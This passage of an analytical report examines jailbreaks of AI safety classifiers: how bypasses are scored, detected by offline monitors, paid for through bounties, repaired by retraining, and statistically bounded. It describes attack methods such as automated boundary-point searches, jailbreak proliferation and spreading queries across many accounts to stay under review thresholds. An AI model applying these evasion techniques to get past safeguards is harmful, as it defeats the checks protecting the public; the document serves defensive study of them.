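The narrow bypass and the secret universal jailbreak have almost the same total score, although most people would worry far more about the universal one. The special role of capability gain seems intended to prevent such results by limiting the rating of the photo-gallery bypass. The universal jailbreak's score also rises from 7 to 12 when someone publishes a tool, even though the model and its classifiers haven't changed. A developer that postponed a fix because the likelihood was low could face a critical problem overnight.

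By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score 0 for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same things. The Forum says a zero means that a developer's usual security practices are enough, not that it should ignore the jailbreak. An official who suspected that the technique would also work on harder targets would give it a higher score. Using the framework would have shown that the two sides disagreed about capability gain, but they would still have needed tests on harder targets to settle the disagreement. On 12 June, according to Anthropic, the government had given it only verbal evidence, which is a weak basis for a score.

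The baseline for capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell before anyone else could find it would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The baseline also includes other companies' models. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an attack that overloads a website, where a jailbreak adds little if a less protected model would already help. When one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other models therefore become less serious on this scale. The scale accurately measures what an attacker gains from one more jailbreak, but a developer's ratings can improve because its competitors' safeguards are worse.

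## Detecting and repairing bypasses after deployment

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it expected some attacks on the classifiers to succeed. Opus 4 was its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections that Anthropic's policy requires for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make CBRN weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could give this much help, but it couldn't rule it out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) gives three aims: to make universal jailbreaks much harder to discover, to identify the ones people find, and to use them to improve the defences.

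The case for detection and repair depends on how long an attacker needs help. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a novice building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If that is right, a jailbreak that works for three days is much less dangerous than one that works all year, and fixing jailbreaks quickly prevents most of the harm.

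### From a flag to a ban

A classifier that checks an answer while the user waits can't use much compute. Offline monitors read conversations afterwards, so they can be larger and slower. Anthropic says this makes them perform better, though they can't block an answer the user has already received. The company uses them to estimate how often people get past the classifiers, collect successful attacks and measure false alarms.

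One flag is weak evidence against a user, but several flags are stronger evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer refers an account to a human reviewer after five flags in a month. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested would have refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so a person who sends 1,000 harmless messages a month can expect one wrong flag every two months. If wrong flags fell at random, only about 170 in a million such people would reach five in a month. The attackers in the last round of that study took 30 hours to find a serious vulnerability, at about 114 queries an hour. If the classifiers flagged 1% of those queries, the account would have about 34 flags.

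Wrong flags are concentrated among certain users, such as toxicology students and vaccine researchers, who will get them every week. A developer that banned accounts by counting flags would therefore ban many of the wrong people, so someone has to read the conversations first. OpenAI's reviewers seem able to recognize obvious misuse, since they banned every active red-teamer in the company's two-day trial.

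Counting flags works best against people who are still searching for a jailbreak, and automated searches raise especially many flags. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak from a forum may raise few or none. Banning an account also leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else until the developer repairs the classifier.

### Thirty days of customer data

Offline monitors can only read conversations that the company has kept. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began storing prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checked each exchange and then deleted it would miss the pattern.

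Stored conversations also let a developer investigate how a jailbreak technique was used before it was reported. If people have been using it for 45 days, a developer with 30 days of data can search for most of them and see what they obtained. Without stored data, the developer can only block future use.

The policy was a problem for businesses that had negotiated zero data retention, under which Anthropic kept neither their prompts nor the answers. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the policy overrode those agreements, applied on other companies' cloud platforms too, and had no opt-out. Ordinary subscribers saw no change because their plans already included a retention period.

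Regulated businesses had the most trouble. Some must follow strict rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. A business that lets another company store its data may also have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Anthropic said it had never trained models on business customers' data without permission, but that didn't solve these problems.

Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after the launch, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. Under the replacement, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered on 1 September, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff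 investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce this system in phases from the autumn, and promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was ready. For those customers, Anthropic temporarily accepted the monitoring gap that it had introduced retention to close.

Having the customer investigate makes sense when an employee is misusing the model or someone has stolen a login, but it is less useful if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic also doesn't explain how an attack found in a customer's private logs would reach the staff who retrain the classifiers. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to address the privacy problem by monitoring traffic without keeping prompts or answers.

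### Paying for bypasses that monitors miss

Monitors may miss an unfamiliar attack for the same reasons the classifiers did. A standing bounty gives outsiders a reason to report such attacks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that draws detailed answers to a set of biological questions. Participants get free access to a copy of the company's latest model with its live classifiers and can report at any time.

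Anthropic has raised its top prize from the $15,000 it offered in 2024. In May 2025, it advertised up to $25,000, while its safeguards report from the same month gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic calculated that $26,000 would pay a skilled attacker $520 an hour if a good universal jailbreak took 50 hours to find, which was the average for the four people who passed every question in the public demonstration. But the 339 participants together spent about 3,700 hours, or 925 for each success, and at that rate the same prize is worth about $28 an hour. That may be too little to attract skilled people who can't be sure of succeeding.

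The bounty also tests the monitors, because Anthropic knows which participants got past the classifiers and can check whether the monitors detected them. The company pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login keys. Anthropic says it might raise the bounty if universal jailbreaks were selling for more.

Participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed. The agreement keeps working techniques away from criminals, who might also adapt a fixed one. It also prevents outsiders from testing whether a repair worked.

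### Retraining on a few examples

A developer may have only one or two examples of a new attack, which is too few to train a classifier. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model summarise an observed attack and then write others in the same style, aimed at different harmful requests. They call this jailbreak proliferation. They generated 1,000 attempts for each of six attack strategies, mixed them with harmless queries and trained an input classifier on the result. They then reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same.

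Retraining the classifier on one example of each strategy cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240. The repair carried over much less completely to unseen variants, cutting their success rate by a factor of more than 15.

When the researchers trained the classifier on all the generated examples, the average success rate across familiar attacks and variants was about 1.3%, compared with 12% when they trained it on the single observed attacks repeated many times. They also had a model write text patterns that block matching messages. This worked well on attacks like those it had seen but much less well on variants.

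Peng and colleagues protected only three models, all released by 2024 and two of them small. They chose the variants in advance, and nobody studied the repaired classifier to design an attack against it. They warn that attackers who know how a developer makes repairs may find ways to exploit the method.

Anthropic ran a similar test on about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty. It split them by date, generated variations on the earlier half and retrained the classifier. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date is more realistic than splitting at random, because developers have to use past attacks to defend against future ones. However, the later prompts were written to attack the old classifier, so their writers weren't trying to evade the retrained one.

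Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two. Deploying it could add days. The evaluation matters because training on more attacks may make a classifier refuse more harmless questions. In this test, the share of biology questions wrongly flagged in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Five repairs that each raised the rate by that much would roughly double it. Anthropic thinks that adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data could probably reverse much of the increase.

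### Repairs to systems in use

Anthropic says it can often adjust a classifier within 1 to 10 days, but an attack that reveals a basic weakness may require a new kind of defence, which could take weeks or months. Anthropic's choice of response depends on how well the jailbreak works, how widely known it is, and how much a repair would inconvenience ordinary users.

There is much less public evidence about how quickly developers repair bypasses. In the clearest dated example, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the Amazon researchers' technique for Fable 5 and had it ready within 18 days of the government's order. That time included reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, so retraining itself may have taken far less. The example shows that a developer can close one known bypass in under three weeks, though with more false alarms. Anthropic gave no figure for variants of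 the technique, so it is unclear how much effort it would take to reopen the bypass.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) gave a less flattering account in December. In July, a security researcher and collaborators from a US software security institute had described several ways around Claude's protections. The researcher now said that one still worked and that Anthropic wasn't answering his emails. The claim is unverified. Even if it is true, Anthropic may have decided the bypass was too minor to justify a fix that would cause more false alarms. But a researcher who gets no reply can't know that and has less reason to report the next bypass.

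### Exposure as a product

A rough measure of the danger from bypasses is

$$\text{exposure} = \text{bypasses per month} \times \text{days each one works} \times \text{users who can apply it}$$

Suppose attackers find two bypasses a month, the developer takes ten days to detect each one and then repairs it immediately, and 50 people can use each bypass throughout those ten days. These numbers are invented.

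| Case | Bypasses per month | Days each one works | Users | User-days of exposure per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Half as many bypasses | 1 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Detection in half the time | 2 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Both | 1 | 5 | 50 | 250 |

Halving the time it takes to detect a bypass helps as much as halving the rate at which attackers discover them, and it may have fewer drawbacks. A developer can make a classifier harder to break by lowering its threshold, but then it refuses more harmless requests. A better offline monitor takes computing and reviewers' time, but users don't notice it.

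Repairs aren't immediate, however. If the ten days consist of six to detect the bypass and four to fix it, halving the detection time leaves seven days, or 700 user-days at 100 users a day. But a public jailbreak spreads, which makes faster detection more valuable. If ten people use it on the first day and ten more join each day, stopping it after five days instead of ten cuts exposure from 550 user-days to 150, a drop of almost three-quarters.

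Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on 10 to 20 percent of days, or fewer. One such jailbreak a month, lasting three to six days, would produce that figure. The company also considers any period when its output classifiers fail and harmful answers get through to be similar to, but worse than, having a universal jailbreak in circulation.

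A patient attacker could still get a lot of help by saving up questions for the days with access. One day in five to ten gives 10 to 20 days of access over a hundred-day project. Anthropic's argument is stronger if novices only discover what they need to ask when something goes wrong in the laboratory.

The product also counts every day of access as equally useful, but a day's usefulness depends on how much the jailbreak damages the model's answers. Anthropic tested one expert-written jailbreak on 24 novices with scientific training but no biology experience, who had up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model and a tool that applied the jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, and the unguarded-model group did significantly better than both. A trial this small could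 easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic cautions against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as useless.

Faster detection may not help when an attacker can get everything they need in one short exchange. If all 50 users learn of each bypass on the first day and need only an hour with it, 100 attempts succeed every month whether detection takes ten days or five. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker against threats that need little guidance, and Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single answer can cause substantial harm. A working exploit for widely used software is one example of such an answer.

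Some bypasses may raise no flags. If monitors catch one bypass in two days, and a silent one lasts 90 days until somebody reports it, then with 50 users each they produce 4,600 user-days of use. Catching the first bypass twice as fast would save only 50 of those. For the silent one, a bug bounty and firms that monitor forums matter more than the number of reviewers.

An attacker can also divide the work among many accounts. On one account, the 34 flags in the earlier example would far exceed the five that bring in a reviewer. Spread over 20 accounts, they average fewer than two each, and each ban would remove only a twentieth of the attacker's access. The developer has to recognise that the accounts belong together, which is much of the reason for keeping data. Anthropic reports that some misuse involves stolen business logins, so the 20 accounts might belong to 20 different companies. Anthropic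 doesn't explain whether its monitors could connect the accounts if each company kept its own logs.

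## What the hours and failure counts can show

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, no one found a universal jailbreak of the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Universal jailbreaks of that system may be very rare, or the campaign may have ended before anyone found one. The result is consistent with both explanations, but it limits how common such jailbreaks could be. Most of the calculations below do not appear in any paper. They apply standard formulas to the counts and hours that developers have published.

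### No universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours

Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of $r$ per hour. The chance that they find none in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$, which falls to 5% when $rT$ is about 3. After $T$ hours without a success, the highest rate that still fits the result at 95% confidence is therefore about $3/T$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

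For 1,736 hours, the upper limit on the rate is about one universal jailbreak every 580 hours. Ten people working full-time would put in 580 hours in about a week and a half. The true rate may be far lower, but the hours alone can't show it. To support a claim of less than one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours, a developer would need about 30,000 hours without a success. At the $20 an hour that Anthropic paid in its first bounty, that would cost about $600,000.

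The same method works when a campaign has a success. With exactly one, 4.7 replaces 3 in the formula.

| Campaign | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks | Highest rate that fits at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty, 2024 | 4,720 | 0 | One per 1,580 hours |
| Public demonstration, 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | One per 780 hours |
| Final system, 2026 paper | 1,736 | 0 | One per 580 hours |
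| Fable 5 cyber bounty, 2026 | Just over 1,000 | 0 | One per 330 hours |

The public demonstration sets a tighter limit than the 2026 campaign, even though somebody broke the system once, because the demonstration had more than twice as many red-teaming hours.

If the final system were as easy to break as the demonstration's appeared to be, at one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, it would still have about a 63% chance of getting through 1,736 hours unbroken. At the same rate, the longer 2024 bounty would have had a 28% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. Neither clean result is therefore strong evidence that the system tested was harder to break than the one in the demonstration.

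The hours are uncertain too. If participants reported 50% more hours than they worked, the true total is about 1,160 hours rather than 1,736, and the limit becomes one universal jailbreak per 390 hours.

### Intervals on the four discovery rates

The 2026 paper ranks four systems by how many high-risk vulnerabilities attackers found per thousand queries. The last column below gives the exact 95% Poisson interval for each rate, the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the count.

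| System | Found | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals include every rate between 0.010 and 0.020. If the four systems were equally robust, chance would produce differences at least this large about a quarter of the time.

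Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is useful. If the final system were no better than the oldest design, a split as favourable as 1 vulnerability against 13 would still happen about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old design, a result that good would happen only about 4.5% of the time, so the move to exchange classifiers probably helped. Ranking the three newer systems against each other is close to guesswork. To reliably tell a rate of 0.009 from one of 0.005, Anthropic would need roughly eight million queries against each system, about forty times as many as in the last round.

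These calculations also assume that only the classifiers changed between rounds, although the questions, bounties and guarded models did too. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the guarded model matters much when comparing the first two systems, because the earlier paper found that the classifiers provide most of the protection. Their view is reasonable for models of similar age, but less so for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the final system guarded.

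The evidence from the last round looks even weaker when only universal jailbreaks are counted. Attackers found four against the oldest design, or one per 174,000 queries. At that rate, a system would get through the last round's 198,000 queries without a universal jailbreak about a third of the time.

The two-stage cascade is a better test, because 569,000 queries had a 96% chance of exposing a weakness of that size. The bounty found no universal jailbreak, at least by the standard of full detail, but experts outside the bounty then found some. Because this campaign had produced the most convincing null result, the later finds suggest that the main problem is something other than sample size.

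### What counts as one trial

The formulas treat each hour or query as a separate trial. Kaur objects that an expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one after seeing the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need a different person who knows nothing of the first attempt. If the whole 1,736-hour campaign is one trial, the exact version of the rule gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that a similar campaign would succeed, which is too high to be of much use.

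Counting each attacker as one trial is a sensible compromise. None of the 183 active participants in the 2024 bounty found a universal jailbreak, so the chance that a similar person would find one is at most about 1.6%. If a thousand such people tried, up to about 16 could still succeed.

Scripts cause a related problem. When attackers send many versions of one idea, the versions tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

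$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of queries in a group and $\rho$ measures how alike their outcomes are. Dividing the number of queries by the design effect gives a rough count of independent ones. If attackers in the last round sent versions in groups of 100, with $\rho$ at 0.1 (both invented), the 198,000 queries were worth about 18,000. The rule of three would then allow one universal jailbreak per 6,000 queries instead of one per 66,000.

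Kaur also argues that nobody can interpret a clean result without knowing how often the same test would expose a weak system. Suppose a campaign would break a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is strong rise ninefold. If the campaign would instead break the strong system 85% of the time, finding nothing raises those odds by only half.

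A developer could estimate how often a red-teaming campaign finds universal jailbreaks that exist by running the same campaign against a system it knows to be weak. Anthropic has unintentionally done something similar. Its paid attackers found universal jailbreaks in the oldest design and the exchange classifier but missed those in the cascade. Three systems are too few to estimate a percentage.

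### Attackers who learn, choose and share

Even a precise rate would be a poor summary of security, because attackers succeed more often as they gain practice. According to Anthropic, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the public demonstration, and four participants did in the last two. If passes had been equally likely at any time in the week, the chance of all four falling in those two days would have been about 1 in 150. The prizes and the fixed order of the levels may explain some of this clustering, but they are also reasons not to assume a steady rate.

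Nobody fully passed Anthropic's demonstration in its first five days, or about 2,600 hours of attempts if people spread their time evenly over the week. If it had ended then, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of one full pass per 880 hours. Over the next two days, there was about one every 260 hours.

An average also combines people with very different skills. If one expert can break a system in 30 hours and 300 casual participants never will, inviting another 300 casual participants would nearly halve the discovery rate, but the expert would still need 30 hours. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked argument that a system is safe enough to release, avoids this problem by plotting a separate curve for each attacker, showing how many harmful requests they get answered as they spend more time. A developer should worry about the best attacker's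 curve, which an average would hide.

Attackers also choose which subjects to target. FAR.AI's random search and its expert-guided search found the same weak points in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between the two methods' success rates across subjects. The random search located the weaknesses well, but it badly underestimated how often an attacker who knew which techniques to combine would succeed.

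A random search can also find no universal jailbreaks when many exist. FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If its 1,000 random attacks were a fair sample of those, up to 0.3% of all combinations, or 300,000 attacks, could be universal even though none of the 1,000 were.

Finally, attackers can share what they find. If a universal jailbreak takes 580 hours to discover and a thousand people then use it, the discovery time averages about 35 minutes per user.

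### How 4.4% becomes a half

The best-known per-attempt figure is the 4.4% of synthetic attacks that got past Anthropic's classifiers for chemical weapons. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p$ at 4.4%, sixteen attempts succeed at least once about 51% of the time, and a hundred succeed 99% of the time.

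A success rate from repeated attempts can't be compared with one from single attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta. They tried each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's answers more random. For 83% of the requests, their grader counted at least one answer as harmful. Another study had reported 88% for its most successful jailbreak of the same model, though the graders differed and many of the 160 requests were not very harmful.

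The formula also depends on how the 4.4% is distributed. Every row in the table below has the same average chance on a single attempt.

| How the 4.4% arises | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 4.4% chance each time | 4.4% | 51% | 99% |
| One request in ten has a 44% chance, the others none | 4.4% | 10% | 10% |
| 4.4% of requests always get through, the others never | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

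In the last row, repeating a failed request is useless, but an attacker who learns which requests work can succeed every time. Chouldechova and colleagues found differences of this kind in real data. As they made a model's answers more random, the average success rate on single attempts stayed at about 20% for most settings, but the success rate over 49 attempts rose because more requests had at least a small chance of succeeding.

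The results of the public demonstration don't fit the first row. Its 339 participants averaged nearly 900 interactions each. With a 4.4% chance on every interaction, about 95% of participants should have passed all eight questions, but only four did. Most of their messages were surely weaker than the attacks on Anthropic's list, and the list had a lower pass mark. Still, the gap is so large that attempts are unlikely to be independent, with the same chance of success each time.

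The grader adds its own errors. If it misses no successful attacks but wrongly passes 1% of failed ones, a measured success rate of 4.4% means a true rate of about 3.4%. When successes are very rare, most of the measured ones may be grading errors. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

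### One answer and ten answers

A weapon maker needs many answers, so succeeding on one request is very different from succeeding on a whole project. If each attempt has a 4.4% chance of success, the chance of getting answers to all ten of a project's questions is practically zero with one attempt per question, about 0.1% with sixteen, and 89% with a hundred. If attempts really were independent, a patient attacker would not need a universal jailbreak. But they would need about 230 attempts on average, and the classifiers would block nearly all of them, which should bring the account to a reviewer's attention.

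Sharma and colleagues use a higher figure in their uplift model, a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer at each of ten steps, which gives about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. A second independent attempt at each step would raise the chance per step to 84% and the chance of getting all ten to 17%. The researchers acknowledge that novices can often recover from a mistake by asking again, so real processes probably allow something like a second attempt.

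The model's main weakness is its assumption that success at one step has no bearing on the next. The bounty's data suggest otherwise. Of the 85 reports that Anthropic counted, slightly more than 30 answered the easiest question with half the detail of an unguarded model. If every question had been that easy and successes were independent, about three to five reports would have answered seven or more questions. Nine did, although most questions were harder. If reports had answered the average question about half as often as the easiest, still independently, the expected number would be well below one. Some of this clustering may come from people who attempted only a few questions, but it would also arise if a wording that works on one question tends to work on others.

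A universal jailbreak is the extreme case, since success at one step then guarantees success at all the others. Let $u$ be the chance that the attacker has one, and let everybody else face the 60% model. The chance of getting $N$ detailed answers is

$$u + (1-u)\times 0.6^N$$

The table uses a value of 1% for $u$, which both of Anthropic's first two campaigns allow. (One team among the demonstration's 339 participants found a universal jailbreak, and the bounty's limit was 1.6%.)

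| Steps | No universal jailbreak | 1% chance of having one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 1.0% |

A possible universal jailbreak adds little to the risk from a short process but accounts for nearly all the risk from a long one, so adding steps eventually stops reducing the risk. Sharma and colleagues calculate a 100,000-fold reduction in risk for a fifty-step process, but a 1% chance of a universal jailbreak would shrink that to about a hundredfold. Their error bars don't cover this possibility because they reflect only random variation within the model, and the researchers say the bars understate the uncertainty for that reason.

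A hundredfold reduction would still be very valuable, but it depends almost entirely on $u$, the number that campaigns with no successes measure worst. $u$ also jumps towards 1 for anyone who can copy a published jailbreak.

### What a campaign would have to publish

Kaur looked at nine public safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one result reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the disclosures indicated how strongly the trials depended on one another. Her proposed template for reporting a clean result has more than twenty entries. A shorter list would let outsiders check most of the claims about a campaign against classifiers.

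| What to publish | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|
| The number of questions, the pass mark and the definition of "universal", fixed in advance | Compare the claim with other campaigns |
| Hours, queries and best result for each attacker, without names | Look at the strongest attackers instead of the average |
| The date of each success, and the rule for ending the campaign | See whether successes were becoming more frequent when it stopped |
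| A rough count of distinct strategies | Judge how many independent trials the queries represent |
| The result of the same campaign on a system with a known weakness | Estimate how often the campaign would miss one |
| The grader's error rates for each system, checked by experts | Correct the success rates |
| The guarded model, prizes and refusal rate in each round | Decide whether two rounds are comparable |
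| Universal jailbreaks found by anyone outside the campaign | Avoid mistaking a clean bounty for an unbroken system |

Cunningham and colleagues report more of this information than most. For every system, they give the number of queries and failures, the refusal rate, and the model it guarded. They also say in a footnote that outside experts broke the cascade. However, they give total hours only for the final system and don't say how many people took part.

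Most of the list would be safe to release, because it describes outcomes and effort, not techniques. Success rates for each question are a possible exception, since they could show attackers which subjects the classifiers protect least. A developer could give those to a government testing institute and publish the rest.

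## Whether more rounds of attack and retraining approach zero failures

Each round of attack and retraining can block known attacks and make new ones harder to invent, but only the second effect can bring failures close to zero.

Suppose 100 techniques work against a system, each round of retraining blocks 90% of the working techniques, and attackers invent 20 more before the next round. The table compares this case with one in which each later round also halves the number of new techniques. All the numbers are hypothetical.

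| After round | Working techniques if attackers always invent 20 more | Working techniques if the number of new ones halves each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 23 | 13 |
| 3 | 22 | 6 |
| 4 | 22 | 3 |

In the middle column, the count settles at about 22 however many rounds the developer runs, while in the last column it approaches zero. The two columns are identical after the first round, and a developer with only a rough count might not tell them apart after the second.

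### Signs of progress

In Anthropic's experiments, classifiers caught more attacks when they were larger or trained on more data. The redesign took much less compute to run and was probably also more robust. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that constitutional classifiers are now "practical and efficient safeguards for large language models".

FAR.AI's automated search, which broke Grok 4.5 for about $58, found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues also found none for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so both companies have resisted public techniques with more than one model.

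0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* reports the steepest fall in working jailbreaks. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three Claude models and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The government's order cut the Fable 5 test short, and 0DIN expected the 11 to rise. Fable's unusually large safety margin may explain some of the drop, because a classifier that blocks more of everything also blocks more jailbreaks. The catalogue also covers only known techniques, which retraining was always likely to block.

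Newer models aren't automatically more robust. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3, the number of universal biology jailbreaks found with experts' help fell from ten to none. In the other four subjects, they found about as many as before, or more. This fits Davies's view that robustness comes from targeted investment.

### Attackers who keep up

Davies also said that every time defenders had made progress, his team at the UK's AI Security Institute had responded with more sophisticated attacks. He thought the field was "a long way from cracking it".

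For example, a few months later UK AISI introduced an automated attack whose only feedback was whether the system had blocked each message. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 to produce a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 for OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The jailbreaks also worked on biological questions not used in the search. With some further prompting, answers from the Anthropic system scored 68% on average on a rubric of technical details, and answers from OpenAI's scored 76%. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

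The paid attackers in Cunningham and colleagues' first round needed about 174,000 queries for each universal jailbreak, fewer than the automated attack. But they also spent 27 hours on each one, while a script sends its queries at almost no cost. A developer's vulnerability discovery rate could therefore fall even as attacks became cheaper.

The $330 doesn't include the months spent inventing the method. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Anthropic's classifiers are mainly meant to stop less skilled people, few of whom could do this.

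*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the same attack, among others, on the three models that Anthropic was then guarding with constitutional classifiers. On 25 harmful biology prompts, the latest classifier let through 92% to 100% of the exchanges, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability. Within months, this attack had confirmed Cunningham and colleagues' worry that attackers would find jailbreaks that damaged the model less than the ones in their study.

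Anthropic and OpenAI had both developed countermeasures before UK AISI published. The later test measured only whether a classifier blocked each exchange, so it would miss any countermeasure that looks for patterns across many conversations. The institute recommends such monitoring because it thinks better classifiers alone may not stop a general search method. But an automated attack also gives developers a cheap supply of strong training examples, which they have lacked until now. It is too early to say whether attackers or developers gain more.

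Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, "We suspect that perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider." It later compared jailbreaks to software flaws, which no program is free of, but added that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

### A problem unsolved since 2013

Image classifiers have already been through many rounds of attack and defence. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier mislabel them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, by researchers at FAR.AI, reviews the next decade of work. When it was written, the best ordinary classifier labelled 91% of the images in a standard test correctly. The best defended classifier could guarantee a correct label for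 77.8% if the attacker made only tiny changes. With changes three times as large, still invisible to people, the guarantee covered 54.6%, less than the 62% that an undefended classifier had labelled correctly in 2012 on unaltered images.

Those numbers are a few years old, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved. They think language models are a harder case, and warn that "another decade of work on adversarial ML may be failing to produce meaningful progress". (Two of the four work at Anthropic.)

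Retraining against attacks is harder for language models than for image classifiers. With images, researchers usually limit the attacker to small changes that leave the correct label the same. An algorithm can then calculate a nearly worst-case change in moments, so the developer can keep generating new examples to train on throughout training. With language models, the attacker can type anything, and nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". The strongest attacks have mostly come from people, so a developer gets a few hundred good examples from a two-month bounty instead of millions overnight.

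Rando and colleagues also point out that researchers now use language models to judge whether an attack succeeded. If the judge resembles the filter, both may overlook the same harmful answers, and the filter will look nearly perfect. Anthropic's campaigns use language models as both filter and judge. Its researchers have read some of the top-scoring answers, which catches harmless answers that the judge counted as successful attacks, but not harmful answers that it scored too low.

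Some evidence suggests that making models more capable won't by itself solve the problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", because systems that outperformed people could still fall to the level of random guessing under attack. The FAR.AI researchers later trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version.

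Published defences for language models have done badly too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, though most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against two defences that rely on careful prompting, fixed lists of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Three others had trained models on known attacks in the hope that the protection would carry over to new ones, but none of the 12 proved robust.

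Nasr and colleagues tested mostly academic defences, each on its own, so the results may not carry over to a commercial system with several layers. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take.

Cryptography is an encouraging precedent. The FAR.AI researchers note that people broke ciphers for thousands of years, yet the latest methods have withstood expert attack for decades. But a modern cipher relies on a precisely defined mathematical problem that would take an impractical amount of computing to solve, and classifiers have no equivalent. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on a GPU cluster shouldn't count as secure in the cryptographer's sense, and UK AISI's attack cost a few hundred dollars.

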